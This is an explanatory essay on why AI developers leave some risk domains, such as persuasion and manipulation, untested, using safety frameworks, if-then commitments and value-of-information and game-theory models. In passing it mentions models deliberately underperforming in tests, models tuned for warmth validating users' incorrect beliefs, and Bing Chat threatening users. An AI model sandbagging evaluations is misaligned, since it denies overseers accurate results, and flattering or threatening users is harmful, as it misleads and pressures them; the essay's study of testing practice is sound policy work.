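# Why AI risks without a planned response go untested, and what could change that

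## How developers decide which risks to test for

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network with no person guiding them. These tests take money, time and the attention of a few experts, so companies have to choose which harms to test for. They tend to choose those where a bad result would change what they do next. Critics argue that this is circular: if nobody has planned a response to a risk, nobody tests for it, and so no evidence emerges that would lead anyone to make a plan. Persuasion, the use of communication to change what people believe or do, is a useful case for examining this problem because the companies disagree about it. In 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dropped persuasion from its main safety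 document, while Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added harmful manipulation to its own.

### What a safety framework contains

A developer's safety framework is a published document that lists the risk domains it tests for and explains what it will do if a test result is bad. A risk domain is a kind of harm that an AI model might cause or enable, such as biological weapons, cyberattack or manipulation. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since published their own, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The early frameworks were voluntary, but California, New York and the European Union have begun to require large developers to publish one (Anthropic, 2026).

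For each risk domain, developers start with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the AI model (or what the model might do by itself), by what steps, and with what damage. Testers use the threat model to decide what to measure, then build an evaluation, or test, which is a structured check of what a model can do or tends to do. The developer also sets a capability threshold in advance. This is a level of ability at which it must add new safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers or tighter protection against theft of the model.

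A planned response is an action that someone has committed to take if a test result crosses a threshold. It may be a safeguard, a delay or a halt to development. Developers also have always-on safeguards, such as a ban on certain uses or monitoring of all traffic, which apply regardless of test results.

Some planned responses are much firmer than others. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found commitments so vague that an outsider could hardly judge whether a planned response was adequate or whether the company had done what it promised. A company that adopted all of its peers' leading practices would score 54%, three times the median score.

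OpenAI is explicit about how a domain gets onto its main list. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) a domain must meet five conditions:

- Someone can trace a plausible route from the model's ability to severe harm.
- Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- The harm is severe, which for OpenAI means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
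- The harm is new, in that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
- The harm strikes at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement (the use of AI to speed up AI research) meet OpenAI's conditions. Five more domains, including nuclear weapons and a model's ability to deliberately underperform in tests, are in what OpenAI calls Research Categories. These are exploratory categories, which a developer studies or tests without the full set of thresholds and required safeguards. The conditions may change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

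### Biological weapons, from threat to safeguard

Very few people know how to make a biological weapon, and only a small fraction of them would want to. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the first frameworks, describes the worry in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that a model that could stand in for an expert adviser would make that knowledge available to anyone with access to the model. The paper considers an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no specialist training. The danger point comes when the model's advice gives such a person a substantial chance, for instance more than one in ten, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

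Testers then ask how close a given model has come to that point. OpenAI's tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea through getting materials to release. Domain experts write the questions, some of them on how to troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. The testers also check whether the model can use tools, for instance to order ingredients online. They work with a version of the model that almost never refuses, since refusals would hide what it can do. Every covered model goes through automated tests, and for each test OpenAI sets a score beforehand that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive, which may involve experts trying to draw dangerous help out of the model, laboratory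 studies, or work by outside evaluators.

OpenAI sets two thresholds for this domain and attaches a planned response to each.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| High | Give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in making a known biological or chemical threat | Secure the model against theft, and put strong safeguards against misuse in place before release |
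| Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat with no human involved | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that the biological risk from its newest models was low, so it activated the response it had planned, known as ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The main part is a set of classifiers, programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* in February 2026 that after nine months and a well-funded randomised trial the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to maintain or strengthen the ASL-3 protections, so for this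 threshold they are close to an always-on safeguard.

A planned response can be a heavy burden on a developer. In August 2026 OpenAI paused work on a model called Astra because it might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached it, the first time the company had placed any model at that level. OpenAI had also been monitoring all Astra sessions that used tools since 7 August, and Constantin estimates the extra computing cost at roughly 20%.

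### Why developers cannot test everything

Tests for a single domain range from easy to impossible. The ideal biological experiment, which nobody can run, would give one group of novices basic equipment and the AI model, give a second group only the equipment, and count how many in each group produced a weapon. A laboratory study with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen comes closest, but the developer has to recruit participants and wait while they work. Karnofsky's paper for the Carnegie Endowment describes another option, in which a human expert plays the part of a future model over chat and researchers learn where novices get stuck. The easiest tests to run are sets of questions about biology and chemistry, which were the most common kind in 2024.

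A model that fails easy questions will almost certainly fail at the real task, so a low score is reassuring, but a high score settles very little. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, expected models to start passing the easy tests and proposed that developers define "limit evals", the hardest tests they could in principle run within a year or so and use for key decisions. Anthropic now reports that its models pass most of the biological tests it can run quickly, so it can't use those tests to argue strongly that the risk is low, or to argue that it is high. The remaining option is to run studies with human participants, which are slow. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial and found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Informative tests therefore take more time and effort with each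 generation of models, at least in biology.

Release schedules also put pressure on the same people. OpenAI says that it now ships better models more often than ever, and gives this as a reason to rely on automated tests with an occasional deep dive. Skilled researchers are also scarce, and a model's full ability shows only when they have time to draw it out. Developers therefore limit their testing even within one domain. OpenAI judges biological threats more severe than chemical ones, gives the biological tests priority, and treats their results as an indicator for both. The choice is starker across domains, because a company cannot use the same expert hours for both a pathogen study and a study of manipulation.

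### The decision-relevance rule

Developers tend to give priority to tests whose results would change what someone does, which may be called the decision-relevance rule. Under this rule, a test ranks low if no one, including the developer and regulators, would act differently after a bad result than after a good one. Such a test is still allowed, but when many others rank above it, it may never be run.

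Suppose a company has one panel of experts free for the two weeks before a release. If the panel finds that the model can coach a novice through making a pathogen, the company will hold the release until new filters work. If the panel instead finds that the model is alarmingly good at manipulation, the company will still release it on the planned date, under the planned usage ban. A company that picks tests whose results could change its decision would therefore have the panel study biology.

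The main argument for the rule is that a test whose result nobody will act on uses up the panel and the fortnight, and delays a test that might have changed the release decision. Decision theorists call the benefit of a test its value of information, meaning how much better they expect a decision to turn out with the result than without it. A test that cannot alter any decision has none. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky argues that safety requirements which demand huge effort for modest benefit pull safety staff away from their top priorities, tempt people to meet the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose, and breed resentment of safety work in general. He is writing about safeguards, but the argument also applies easily to tests whose results nobody will act on.

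OpenAI already works in roughly this way when it decides what to test. Its framework applies to a new deployment if the model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. Where OpenAI has already dealt with the risk, a fresh result would change little. (It still counts every new frontier model that it plans to release as covered.)

The rule as stated covers any action by anyone, planned or not. But the people who schedule tests have to guess in advance whether a result would change anything, and the clearest sign that it would is a written commitment to act.

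### If-then commitments

The best-known proposal for writing such commitments is the if-then commitment. The developer commits that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay release or further development until they are. Karnofsky worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, he argues that a commitment gives test designers a "clear, action-relevant goal", since the test has to show whether the model is close to the threshold. It also lets people who disagree about the future sign the same document, because those who expect the dangerous ability soon can expect safeguards soon, while those who doubt it will ever arrive can expect to pay for little beyond the tests.

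Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI scientists, recommended if-then commitments with many co-authors in a policy paper in *Science*, according to the forum post *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*. Anthropic based its 2023 policy on this principle, and by December 2024 sixteen companies had announced plans to publish similar frameworks.

Karnofsky intends the method for threats with a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion, from an ability that might emerge fairly soon. The safeguards must also be hard enough to need preparation. If a safeguard is quick and cheap, Karnofsky thinks the developer should adopt it as soon as the risk looks at all plausible, without waiting for a threshold. Karnofsky arrives at six abilities, including some related to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack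 and the automation of AI research, and one that would make professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective. Karnofsky considers the method a poor fit for harms that build up over many small incidents, which people may handle better by watching for trouble and reacting to it.

Experience with these commitments has been mixed. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better classifiers, and Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without a policy very like this one. But he now also thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than they seemed in 2023. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its competitors do from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following alone.

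### The neglect loop

Critics argue that the decision-relevance rule can create a cycle of neglect. If nobody has planned a response to a risk, testing for it would not change any decision, so nobody runs the test. Without the test, there is no evidence of how dangerous models have become in that domain, so nobody sees a reason to plan a response.

- No planned response leads to no test.
- No test leads to no evidence.
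- No evidence leads to no planned response.

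## What a test is worth when nobody will act on it

The neglect loop starts from the claim that a test is not worth running if nobody has planned a response. Decision theorists can calculate what a test is worth, so we can check when the claim is true and how much a company loses by acting on it.

A test's value of information is the expected payoff of deciding with its result minus the expected payoff of deciding without it. Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (2000, first published in 1961), wanted to make the theory of utility and subjective probability usable for everyday sampling problems, such as how many items to inspect before accepting a shipment. In 1966 the engineer Ronald Howard objected that the mathematical theory of communication, which measures information by probabilities alone, leaves out how much the information matters to someone with a choice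 to make.

### A release decision in numbers

Suppose a developer is about to release a model and thinks there is a 5% probability that it is dangerous in one risk domain, such as manipulation. The company could build a safeguard, which would cost 30 to develop and 20 to deploy. If the model is dangerous, the safeguard averts harm of 800. If the model is harmless, the money is wasted. The company could also run a perfect test, one that always gives the right answer, for 5. These figures are illustrative, and the unit could be millions of dollars.

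The table shows each plan's expected gain or loss relative to releasing the model with no test and no safeguard, which is set at 0.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Test, with no safeguard to follow | −5 | −5 |
| Safeguard, with no test | 0.05 × 800 − 30 − 20 | −10 |
| Test, then develop and deploy the safeguard if the model is dangerous | 0.05 × (800 − 50) − 5 | +32.5 |
| Develop the safeguard, then test, then deploy it if the model is dangerous | 0.05 × (800 − 20) − 30 − 5 | +4 |

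Buying only the test costs money and brings no benefit. Buying only the safeguard is also a bad deal, because the company spends 50 to avert an expected harm of 40. Buying both is a very good deal, because the company can test first and pay for the safeguard only in the one case in twenty where it is useful.

The +4 applies when a safeguard takes too long to build after a bad result, so the company must spend the 30 in advance, usually on a safeguard it turns out not to need. Karnofsky recommends if-then commitments for safeguards that need preparation, and +4 is the more realistic figure for those. It is still positive, but a slightly more expensive test or a slightly lower estimate of the danger would eliminate it.

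This assumes that the company counts the full harm of 800, although most of it would fall on other people. If it counted less than about 19% of the harm, even the plan worth +32.5 would look like a loss, and the company would leave the domain untested whether or not anyone had planned a response.

### The formula

Write *a* for an action the company could take, *s* for a possible state of the world (dangerous or harmless), P(*s*) for the probability of that state and U(*a*, *s*) for the payoff of the action in that state. The value of a perfect test, before subtracting its price, is

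V = Σ P(*s*) · max U(*a*, *s*) − max Σ P(*s*) · U(*a*, *s*)

where Σ adds up over the states and "max" picks the best action. On the left of the minus sign the company learns the state and then picks the best action for it. On the right it has to pick a single action for both states. In the example the left side is 0.05 × 750 + 0.95 × 0 = 37.5. The right side is 0, because doing nothing beats building the safeguard blind. The test is therefore worth 37.5, and the company gains 32.5 after paying for it.

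Real tests make mistakes. An imperfect test produces a result *y*, and the company has to work out how probable each state is in the light of that result, which it does with Bayes' rule. The formula becomes

V = Σ P(*y*) · max Σ P(*s* | *y*) · U(*a*, *s*) − max Σ P(*s*) · U(*a*, *s*)

where P(*s* | *y*) is the probability of the state given the result, and the outer sum runs over the possible results.

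Suppose the test flags 80% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of harmless ones (its specificity). It then flags 13.5% of all models: 4% are dangerous and 9.5% are false alarms. A flagged model has a 4 in 13.5, or about 30%, chance of being dangerous, so the safeguard is easily worth its cost. A cleared model has about a 1.2% chance, so the safeguard is not worth it. Using the safeguard only after a flag averts 0.04 × 800 = 32 of harm and costs 0.135 × 50 = 6.75 for safeguards plus 5 for the test, a net gain of 20.25.

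Compared with a perfect test, the errors add a loss of 12.25, with 4.75 from false alarms and 7.5 from missed dangers, although the test misses only one model in a hundred. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025), a paper on designing safety tests, says that decision-makers need clear-cut results for high-stakes choices and warns that an evaluation that fails to reveal a dangerous capability can lead them to take serious risks.

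Ignoring the cost of testing, the value of information is never negative. Let *a*\* be the action the company would take with no test. The company can still take *a*\* after any result, so its best action given that result is at least as good. Averaged over all the results, always taking *a*\* does as well as not testing, so choosing the best action after each result does at least as well. The information has zero value only when *a*\* is still a best choice after every possible result.

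The proof applies to a decision-maker who can ignore a test result without being harmed by it. That may not be true of a company that fears leaks, lawsuits or a public row over a bad result, and even a free test can leave such a company worse off than not testing.

### Two opposite ways for a test to be worth nothing

Since the value is zero only when no result would change the best action, a test can be worthless for two opposite reasons.

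A company may do nothing whatever the result of a test, perhaps because nobody has designed a safeguard or has the authority to delay the release. The only available action is then to release the model as it is, so both sides of the formula come to 0, and a test that costs 5 has a net value of −5. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) says that the practical value of testing for dangerous abilities depends on whether the findings inform deployment decisions, and that other priorities may override even an accurate result.

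The other is that the company will deploy the safeguard anyway. A law may require it, or the company may have made it an always-on safeguard, as Anthropic has nearly done with its protections against biological misuse. Again only one action is available and the test is worth nothing. (If the company were willing to drop the safeguard after a clean result, the perfect test would save it 50 in 95% of cases, and would be well worth running.)

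Neither company runs the test, so the two look the same from outside. But one leaves the public exposed to an expected harm of 40, and the other to none. A list of untested domains is therefore weak evidence of neglect until someone checks which safeguards are already in place.

### When a test is worth its price

*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* states that tests are useful only if the result is likely to influence how the doctor manages the patient. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer turned this principle into a model in 1975 and 1980. In their model, the doctor should neither test nor treat below one probability of disease, and should treat without testing above a second, higher probability. A test is useful only when the probability falls between the two.

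*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives the formulas, which apply directly to the developer's problem. Let H be the loss from treating someone who is healthy, B the gain from treating someone who is ill, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. For the developer, H is the 50 it wastes by safeguarding a harmless model, and B is 800 − 50 = 750.

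| Threshold | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| With no test available, act above this probability | H / (H + B) | 6.25% |
| Below this, even a bad result should not lead to action | (1 − Sp)H / [(1 − Sp)H + Se·B] | 0.8% |
| Above this, even a clean result should not prevent action | Sp·H / [Sp·H + (1 − Se)B] | 23% |

These thresholds leave out the price of the test, which narrows the range. At a price of 5, the test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity is worth running when the probability of danger is between about 1.7% and 21%. The perfect test is worth running between about 0.7% (5 ÷ 750) and 90%. The example's 5% is well inside both ranges, so a company that leaves this domain untested is making a mistake, though it would be right to do so if the probability were 0.5%.

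Higher stakes lower both ends of the range of probabilities in which a test is useful. If the safeguard averted harm of 8,000, the perfect test would break even at a probability of about 0.06%, which helps to explain why companies test for biological weapons even when they think the danger is unlikely. The same thing happens in medicine. De Rooij and colleagues report a study of hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. Doctors' choices implied that a test was useful when the probability of tuberculosis was between 8.2% and 97% for stable patients, and between 0.08% and 23% for unstable ones.

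Doctors do not always follow the formulas, though. For one common form of tuberculosis, the calculated threshold for treatment is about 2% to 3%, yet most doctors say they would not treat below 20% to 50%. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors may feel worse about harm they cause by treating than about harm they allow by not treating. In one of the studies they review, including cost and regret in the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%.

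If company leaders hesitate in the same way, a test can lose its value even when a safeguard is available. A flag from the imperfect test raises the probability of danger to only 30%, so executives who would delay a release only if they were at least 40% sure of danger would ignore the flag, and the test would be worth nothing to them. This could happen even at a company that has included a safeguard in its planning documents.

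### When two teams wait for each other

So far a single decision-maker has chosen both the test and the safeguard, and would obviously choose to do both. In companies, one team often runs evaluations while another builds safeguards, and each plans its quarter around what it expects the other to do. Assume both teams want what is best for the company and the public, so they share the payoffs from the example. If the safeguards team takes part, it builds only when the model is dangerous if it has a test result, and otherwise builds without knowing whether the model is dangerous.

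| | Safeguards team stays out | Safeguards team takes part |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing team does not test** | 0 | −10 |
| **Testing team tests** | −5 | +32.5 |

If the testing team expects no safeguard, it does not test, because testing would yield −5 instead of 0. If the safeguards team expects no test, it does not build, because building would yield −10 instead of 0. Neither team can improve the result by changing course alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. The bottom right-hand corner, where both teams act, is also an equilibrium, because a team that dropped out would turn a gain of 32.5 into a loss. The company can therefore settle at 0 or at +32.5 with the same people and the same beliefs about the danger.

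The two states exist because the test and the safeguard are complements. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of research on how organisations fit their parts together, defines complements as elements where doing more of one increases the return from doing more of the other. The safeguard raises the return on testing from −5 to +42.5, and the test raises the return on the safeguard from −10 to +37.5. Both increases are 47.5, the cost of the needless safeguards that the test prevents.

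Economists studied this structure to explain why an economy might stay in a slump. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, showed that when each player's best level of effort rises with everyone else's, an economy can have several equilibria, some better for everyone than others. It can stay in a poor one because no player gains by raising effort alone, and they call this a coordination failure. They also proved that this complementarity is necessary for several equilibria but not sufficient, because each player's best effort must also respond strongly enough to the others'.

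In the example, the outcome depends on the probability of danger. Above 6.25%, the safeguards team would build a safeguard even without a test, so doing nothing is not a stable state. Below about 0.7%, the test is not worth running even if the team would act on the result, so doing nothing is the only stable state and also the right one. The company can get stuck in the wrong state only between those figures. The critics' worry therefore applies to risks that seem too unlikely to justify building a safeguard without a test but likely enough to justify testing.

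Even in that range, each team should hold back only if it is fairly sure the other won't act. The testing team should test if it sees more than about an 11% chance that the safeguards team will take part, and the safeguards team should take part if it sees more than about a 21% chance of a test. At exactly those odds both teams are indifferent, which is a third equilibrium, but *Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) reports that mixed equilibria like this one are unstable in such games. The teams move to the good state if both become a little more confident in each other, and back to the bad one if both become a little less confident.

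Safeguards that are slow to develop make the bad state harder to leave. When the company must develop the safeguard before the test, the value in the bottom right-hand cell of the table falls from +32.5 to +4. The testing team then needs a 26% chance that the safeguard will be there, while the safeguards team, whose work is expensive and has to come first, needs a 53% chance that the test will happen.

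The outcome of an unplanned test also depends on which team reacts first. If the safeguards team sees the test and starts to prepare before the testing team cuts the budget, the company moves to the good state. If the testing team first notices that nobody is preparing a response, it cancels the next test and the company returns to 0. A manager with authority over both teams could avoid the problem by ordering the test and the response together. That is harder when a company runs the test and a regulator would have to respond.

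### The same decision, release after release

A company makes this choice again with every new model. Bayes' rule describes how its estimate of the danger changes with evidence. The new odds of danger equal the old odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the model were dangerous, divided by the probability of that evidence if the model were harmless.

A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. A flag from the imperfect test multiplies those odds by 8 (80% divided by 10%), which raises the estimate to 30%. A clean result multiplies them by about 0.22 (20% divided by 90%), which lowers the estimate to 1.2%. Without a test, the estimate stays at 5%, so at the next release both teams do the same arithmetic and make the same choice.

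If each of ten successive models has an independent 5% chance of being dangerous, there is a 40% chance that at least one is. The estimate for the eleventh will still be 5% if nobody has noticed any harm or traced it to a model. Over the ten releases, the company will have given up an expected gain of 325.

Mathematicians have studied a related trap in bandit problems, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces two machines with unknown odds and has to decide at each turn whether to play the one that looks better or try the other to learn more. William Thompson described the problem in 1933 with medical treatments in mind. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, quotes Peter Whittle's story that the problem so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany.

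The trap is easiest to see when one machine always pays the same known amount. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) explains it for any rule that depends only on the player's current estimates. Once such a rule selects the known machine, the player learns nothing new about the other one. The estimates therefore stay the same, and the rule keeps selecting the known machine forever, even if the other machine is better.

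A far-sighted rule can lead into this trap too. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974), Michael Rothschild considered a shop that does not know how its customers respond to prices and learns from each sale. The shop follows the best long-run policy, which includes experiments. According to Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Rothschild showed that even this shop may never find out how its customers respond. It may have a run of bad luck with the better price, give up on it and never return. Economists call this incomplete learning. Harrison and colleagues note that in later work on the problem the result depends crucially on discounting, which means counting future profits for less than present ones. For a shop that discounts, the next experiment will at some point cost more today than it could bring in later.

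The developer can also fall into Rothschild's trap. After one clean result from the imperfect test, its estimate that the domain is dangerous falls to 1.2%, below the 1.7% at which another such test is worth its cost. A developer that weighs one test at a time will stop there, even though the test had a 20% chance of missing a real danger.

A company may also see plenty of data and learn nothing from it. Harrison and colleagues describe a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is true. Both curves predict that half the customers will buy at a price of 1, so sales at that price, however many, cannot help the seller tell them apart. If the seller gives one of the curves a probability of two thirds, 1 is also the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer. A seller who maximizes that revenue will keep charging 1 and never learn which curve is true. A developer with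 millions of users may be in the same position if manipulated users leave the same trace in its data as other users.

Harrison and colleagues found that small changes to the seller's rule fix the problem. A seller who always keeps some distance from the uninformative price finds the true curve exponentially fast. That seller's total expected loss, relative to one who knew the curve from the start, stays below a fixed limit no matter how many customers come. Proposals to reserve some testing effort for neglected domains rest on similar reasoning.

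The comparison with bandits has limits. Rothschild's shop has tried the price that it abandons, while a company in the neglect loop may never have run a single test. The slot machine also pays the gambler directly, whereas a company gains from a test only if someone acts on the result. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* has another example that is a closer match, with a hundred machines. One of them never gives the best reward, but playing it is the fastest way to learn about the others. Many standard methods ignore that machine because they choose by reward and don't consider what the player would learn.

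Bandit theory does help with the question of whether having more developers would solve the problem, since any of them could run the test and share the result. *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) surveys models in which several players face the same machine with unknown payoffs and see one another's results. Each player is tempted to let the others do the experimenting. In some of these models, a player will also experiment to encourage the others to start.

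That encouragement disappears when the only possible news is a discovery that makes further experiments worthwhile. Testing a neglected domain looks like this, because only discovering a danger would justify more testing, and every clean result makes the next test look less useful. In such models, a group of players stops experimenting at the same level of doubt as a single player would, and the total amount of experimentation doesn't depend on the number of players. If the comparison holds, a dozen developers would share the cost of testing but do no more of it in total than one would.

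The machine in these models also stays the same while nobody plays it, but developers release more capable AI models every few months. The 5% was an estimate for one AI model, and a company that applies it to the next one without a test is assuming that the new model's extra abilities have not made it more dangerous.

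## The argument for the neglect loop, premise by premise

In a simple model, a company can leave a domain untested by mistake and repeat the mistake at every release. Whether real companies do this depends on how they choose tests, what they count as evidence and who else is looking for risks. The critics make claims about all three in an argument with five premises.

1. Developers spend testing effort where a result would change what someone does.
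2. In some risk domains, nobody has planned a response.
3. Tests in those domains therefore rank low, and nobody runs them.
4. Without the tests, the kind of evidence that developers accept under their safety frameworks does not appear.
5. Developers plan responses only when they have evidence of that kind.

The conclusion is that such a domain stays untested, however large the risk is.

The true size of a risk does not affect whether a developer tests for it, because the developer can respond only to its own estimate, which stays the same without a test. The loop therefore leaves underestimated risks untested, since a developer would test a domain it already thought catastrophic.

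Some of the premises are false as written because "nobody" and "only" are too strong. The version worth defending uses "hardly anybody" and "mostly" instead, and has a weaker conclusion, that developers test such a domain later and less than its risk warrants.

### Whose decisions count

Whether the first premise is true depends on who counts as "someone". A test result can be useful to people who didn't order the test. A government may write a law because of it, a rival may check its own model for the same ability, and users may become more careful. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, argues that to respond well, governments, regulators and society need reliable measurements of what models can do. On this view, almost every competent test has some value, whatever the developer has planned.

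European law comes close to the same view. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the large-scale risks their models may pose. The principle of proportionality limits what the regulator can demand. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to tests. A test must give real information about the risk, be the least burdensome of the equally effective options, and not impose a burden that clearly outweighs its benefit. How informative a test is depends on whether it is realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. None of these criteria requires that anyone has planned a response. Where nobody has estimated a risk yet, early signs such as the model's training data or its likely number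 of users could guide the choice of test.

Critics can accept all this and still object that the person who schedules tests usually works for the developer. The developer pays for the test while much of the benefit goes to other people, and it knows its own commitments but can't foresee a law that a bad result might lead to. Outsiders can also act only on results that reach them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers know how their models performed in internal tests and leave much of that information unpublished. Even the evidence that firms submit can mislead. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on federal AI policy in the United States, describes the danger of information capture, in which regulated firms gain control over a decision through the volume and technical complexity of what they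 submit.

The premise therefore describes reasonably well how developers schedule tests if "someone" means the developer, but it is good advice only if "someone" includes everybody who might act.

### Safeguards that are always on

A domain with no planned response may still have always-on safeguards, such as a usage ban. Some protection also carries over from other domains. In his Carnegie Endowment paper on if-then commitments, Karnofsky observed that many threats call for the same safeguards, such as strong security for a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). He thought these safeguards would probably also help against risks nobody has anticipated yet.

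However, an always-on safeguard makes a test unnecessary only if it would be good enough even for a dangerous model. The developer can't judge that without some idea of what the model can do.

A ban can even make matters worse as models improve. In 2024 both OpenAI and Anthropic prohibited political persuasion in their usage policies. Karnofsky pointed out that if a model became a very strong persuader, a ban might leave it mainly to people willing to break the rules or steal the model, which could give their side a systematic advantage in elections. It might then be better to let everyone use the model for persuasion, although that could make it easier to turn wealth into political power. The choice would depend on how persuasive the model was and whether it persuaded with true information or false claims. A test could therefore change the decision even where a safeguard already exists.

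So the second premise should cover only domains where the existing safeguards would fall short if the model proved dangerous. There are fewer of these than there are domains without a plan.

### Cheap tests

A test that ranks low may still get done if it takes very few resources. Mougan and colleagues propose that evaluators start with undemanding methods, such as multiple-choice questions, and use more demanding tests only when the first results are unclear, when models get nearly everything right, or when the risk looks higher.

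Their example is a criminal who uses a model to find unknown flaws in open-source software. One test of this ability, HonestCyberEval, shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. It is cheap to run and screens out weak models. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers a larger and more varied set of flaws and appears to be the most expensive of the three. Running at least the cheapest test in every domain would leave none wholly untested.

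But someone has to build even the cheapest test before anyone can run it. Mougan and colleagues distinguish the cost of developing a test from the cost of running it, and for software flaws, researchers had already built three tests. In a domain nobody has planned for, the test's developer may have to start from nothing. Once models pass the cheap test, the next one requires experts who are also needed for work on biology and cyberattack.

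*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* offers some evidence that developers rarely look for risks outside the domains they already cover. Most of the twelve companies it assessed scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrated on predefined categories such as cyberattack and weapons and had no process for detecting new threats. These scores measure written commitments, so a company may be doing more than its framework promises.

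### Evidence from outside the company

Evidence of a risk can appear even when the developer runs no test, so the fourth premise would be false if it ruled this out. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) evaluated models in seven risk areas and put most of the models in a "yellow zone" for persuasion and manipulation. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tuned models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating a user's incorrect beliefs, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. Incidents also provide evidence. After Microsoft launched the chatbot Bing Chat in February 2023, users found that it sometimes threatened them.

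The premise concerns only evidence that would lead a developer to set a threshold. OpenAI, for instance, wants a test that closely tracks the potential for severe harm, and an experiment on volunteers' opinions may not meet that standard. Outside researchers also have less access to the most capable models. Few could build a leading model to study, because developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies keep internal models that are more capable than the ones they release.

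Incidents are most informative when the harm is sudden and visible. Someone whose bank account has been emptied will report it, but someone whom a chatbot has slowly talked into a false belief has no reason to, because the belief now seems true. Companies also control much of the record of incidents. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, note that Microsoft never published a report on the Bing Chat episode, although an account of the technical choices behind it could have helped other researchers.

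Outside evidence therefore weakens the fourth premise a good deal in domains with conspicuous incidents, but much less for harms that build up gradually and leave no obvious trace. The loop is most plausible for these gradual harms.

### Planning by foresight

Biological weapons are a counterexample to the fifth premise. In September 2024 Karnofsky thought that even the most powerful models were not yet capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already published biological thresholds. These companies planned before they had evidence of danger, and several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule the danger out.

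People have acted on foresight in other fields. Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, once asked physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information, to judge how easily such weapons might spread. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway on global warming and the ozone hole. In both cases, scientists predicted damage before anyone detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it.

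Planners for biological risks, however, could extrapolate from past events. Terrorists had already tried to make chemical and biological weapons, and the Covid-19 pandemic had shown that a disease can cost trillions of dollars. Planners for manipulation have no comparable catastrophe to extrapolate from, and Karnofsky found it difficult to put a figure on the damage from a manipulated election. Without precedents, planners are more likely to ask for test results before they commit to anything, and then the fifth premise applies.

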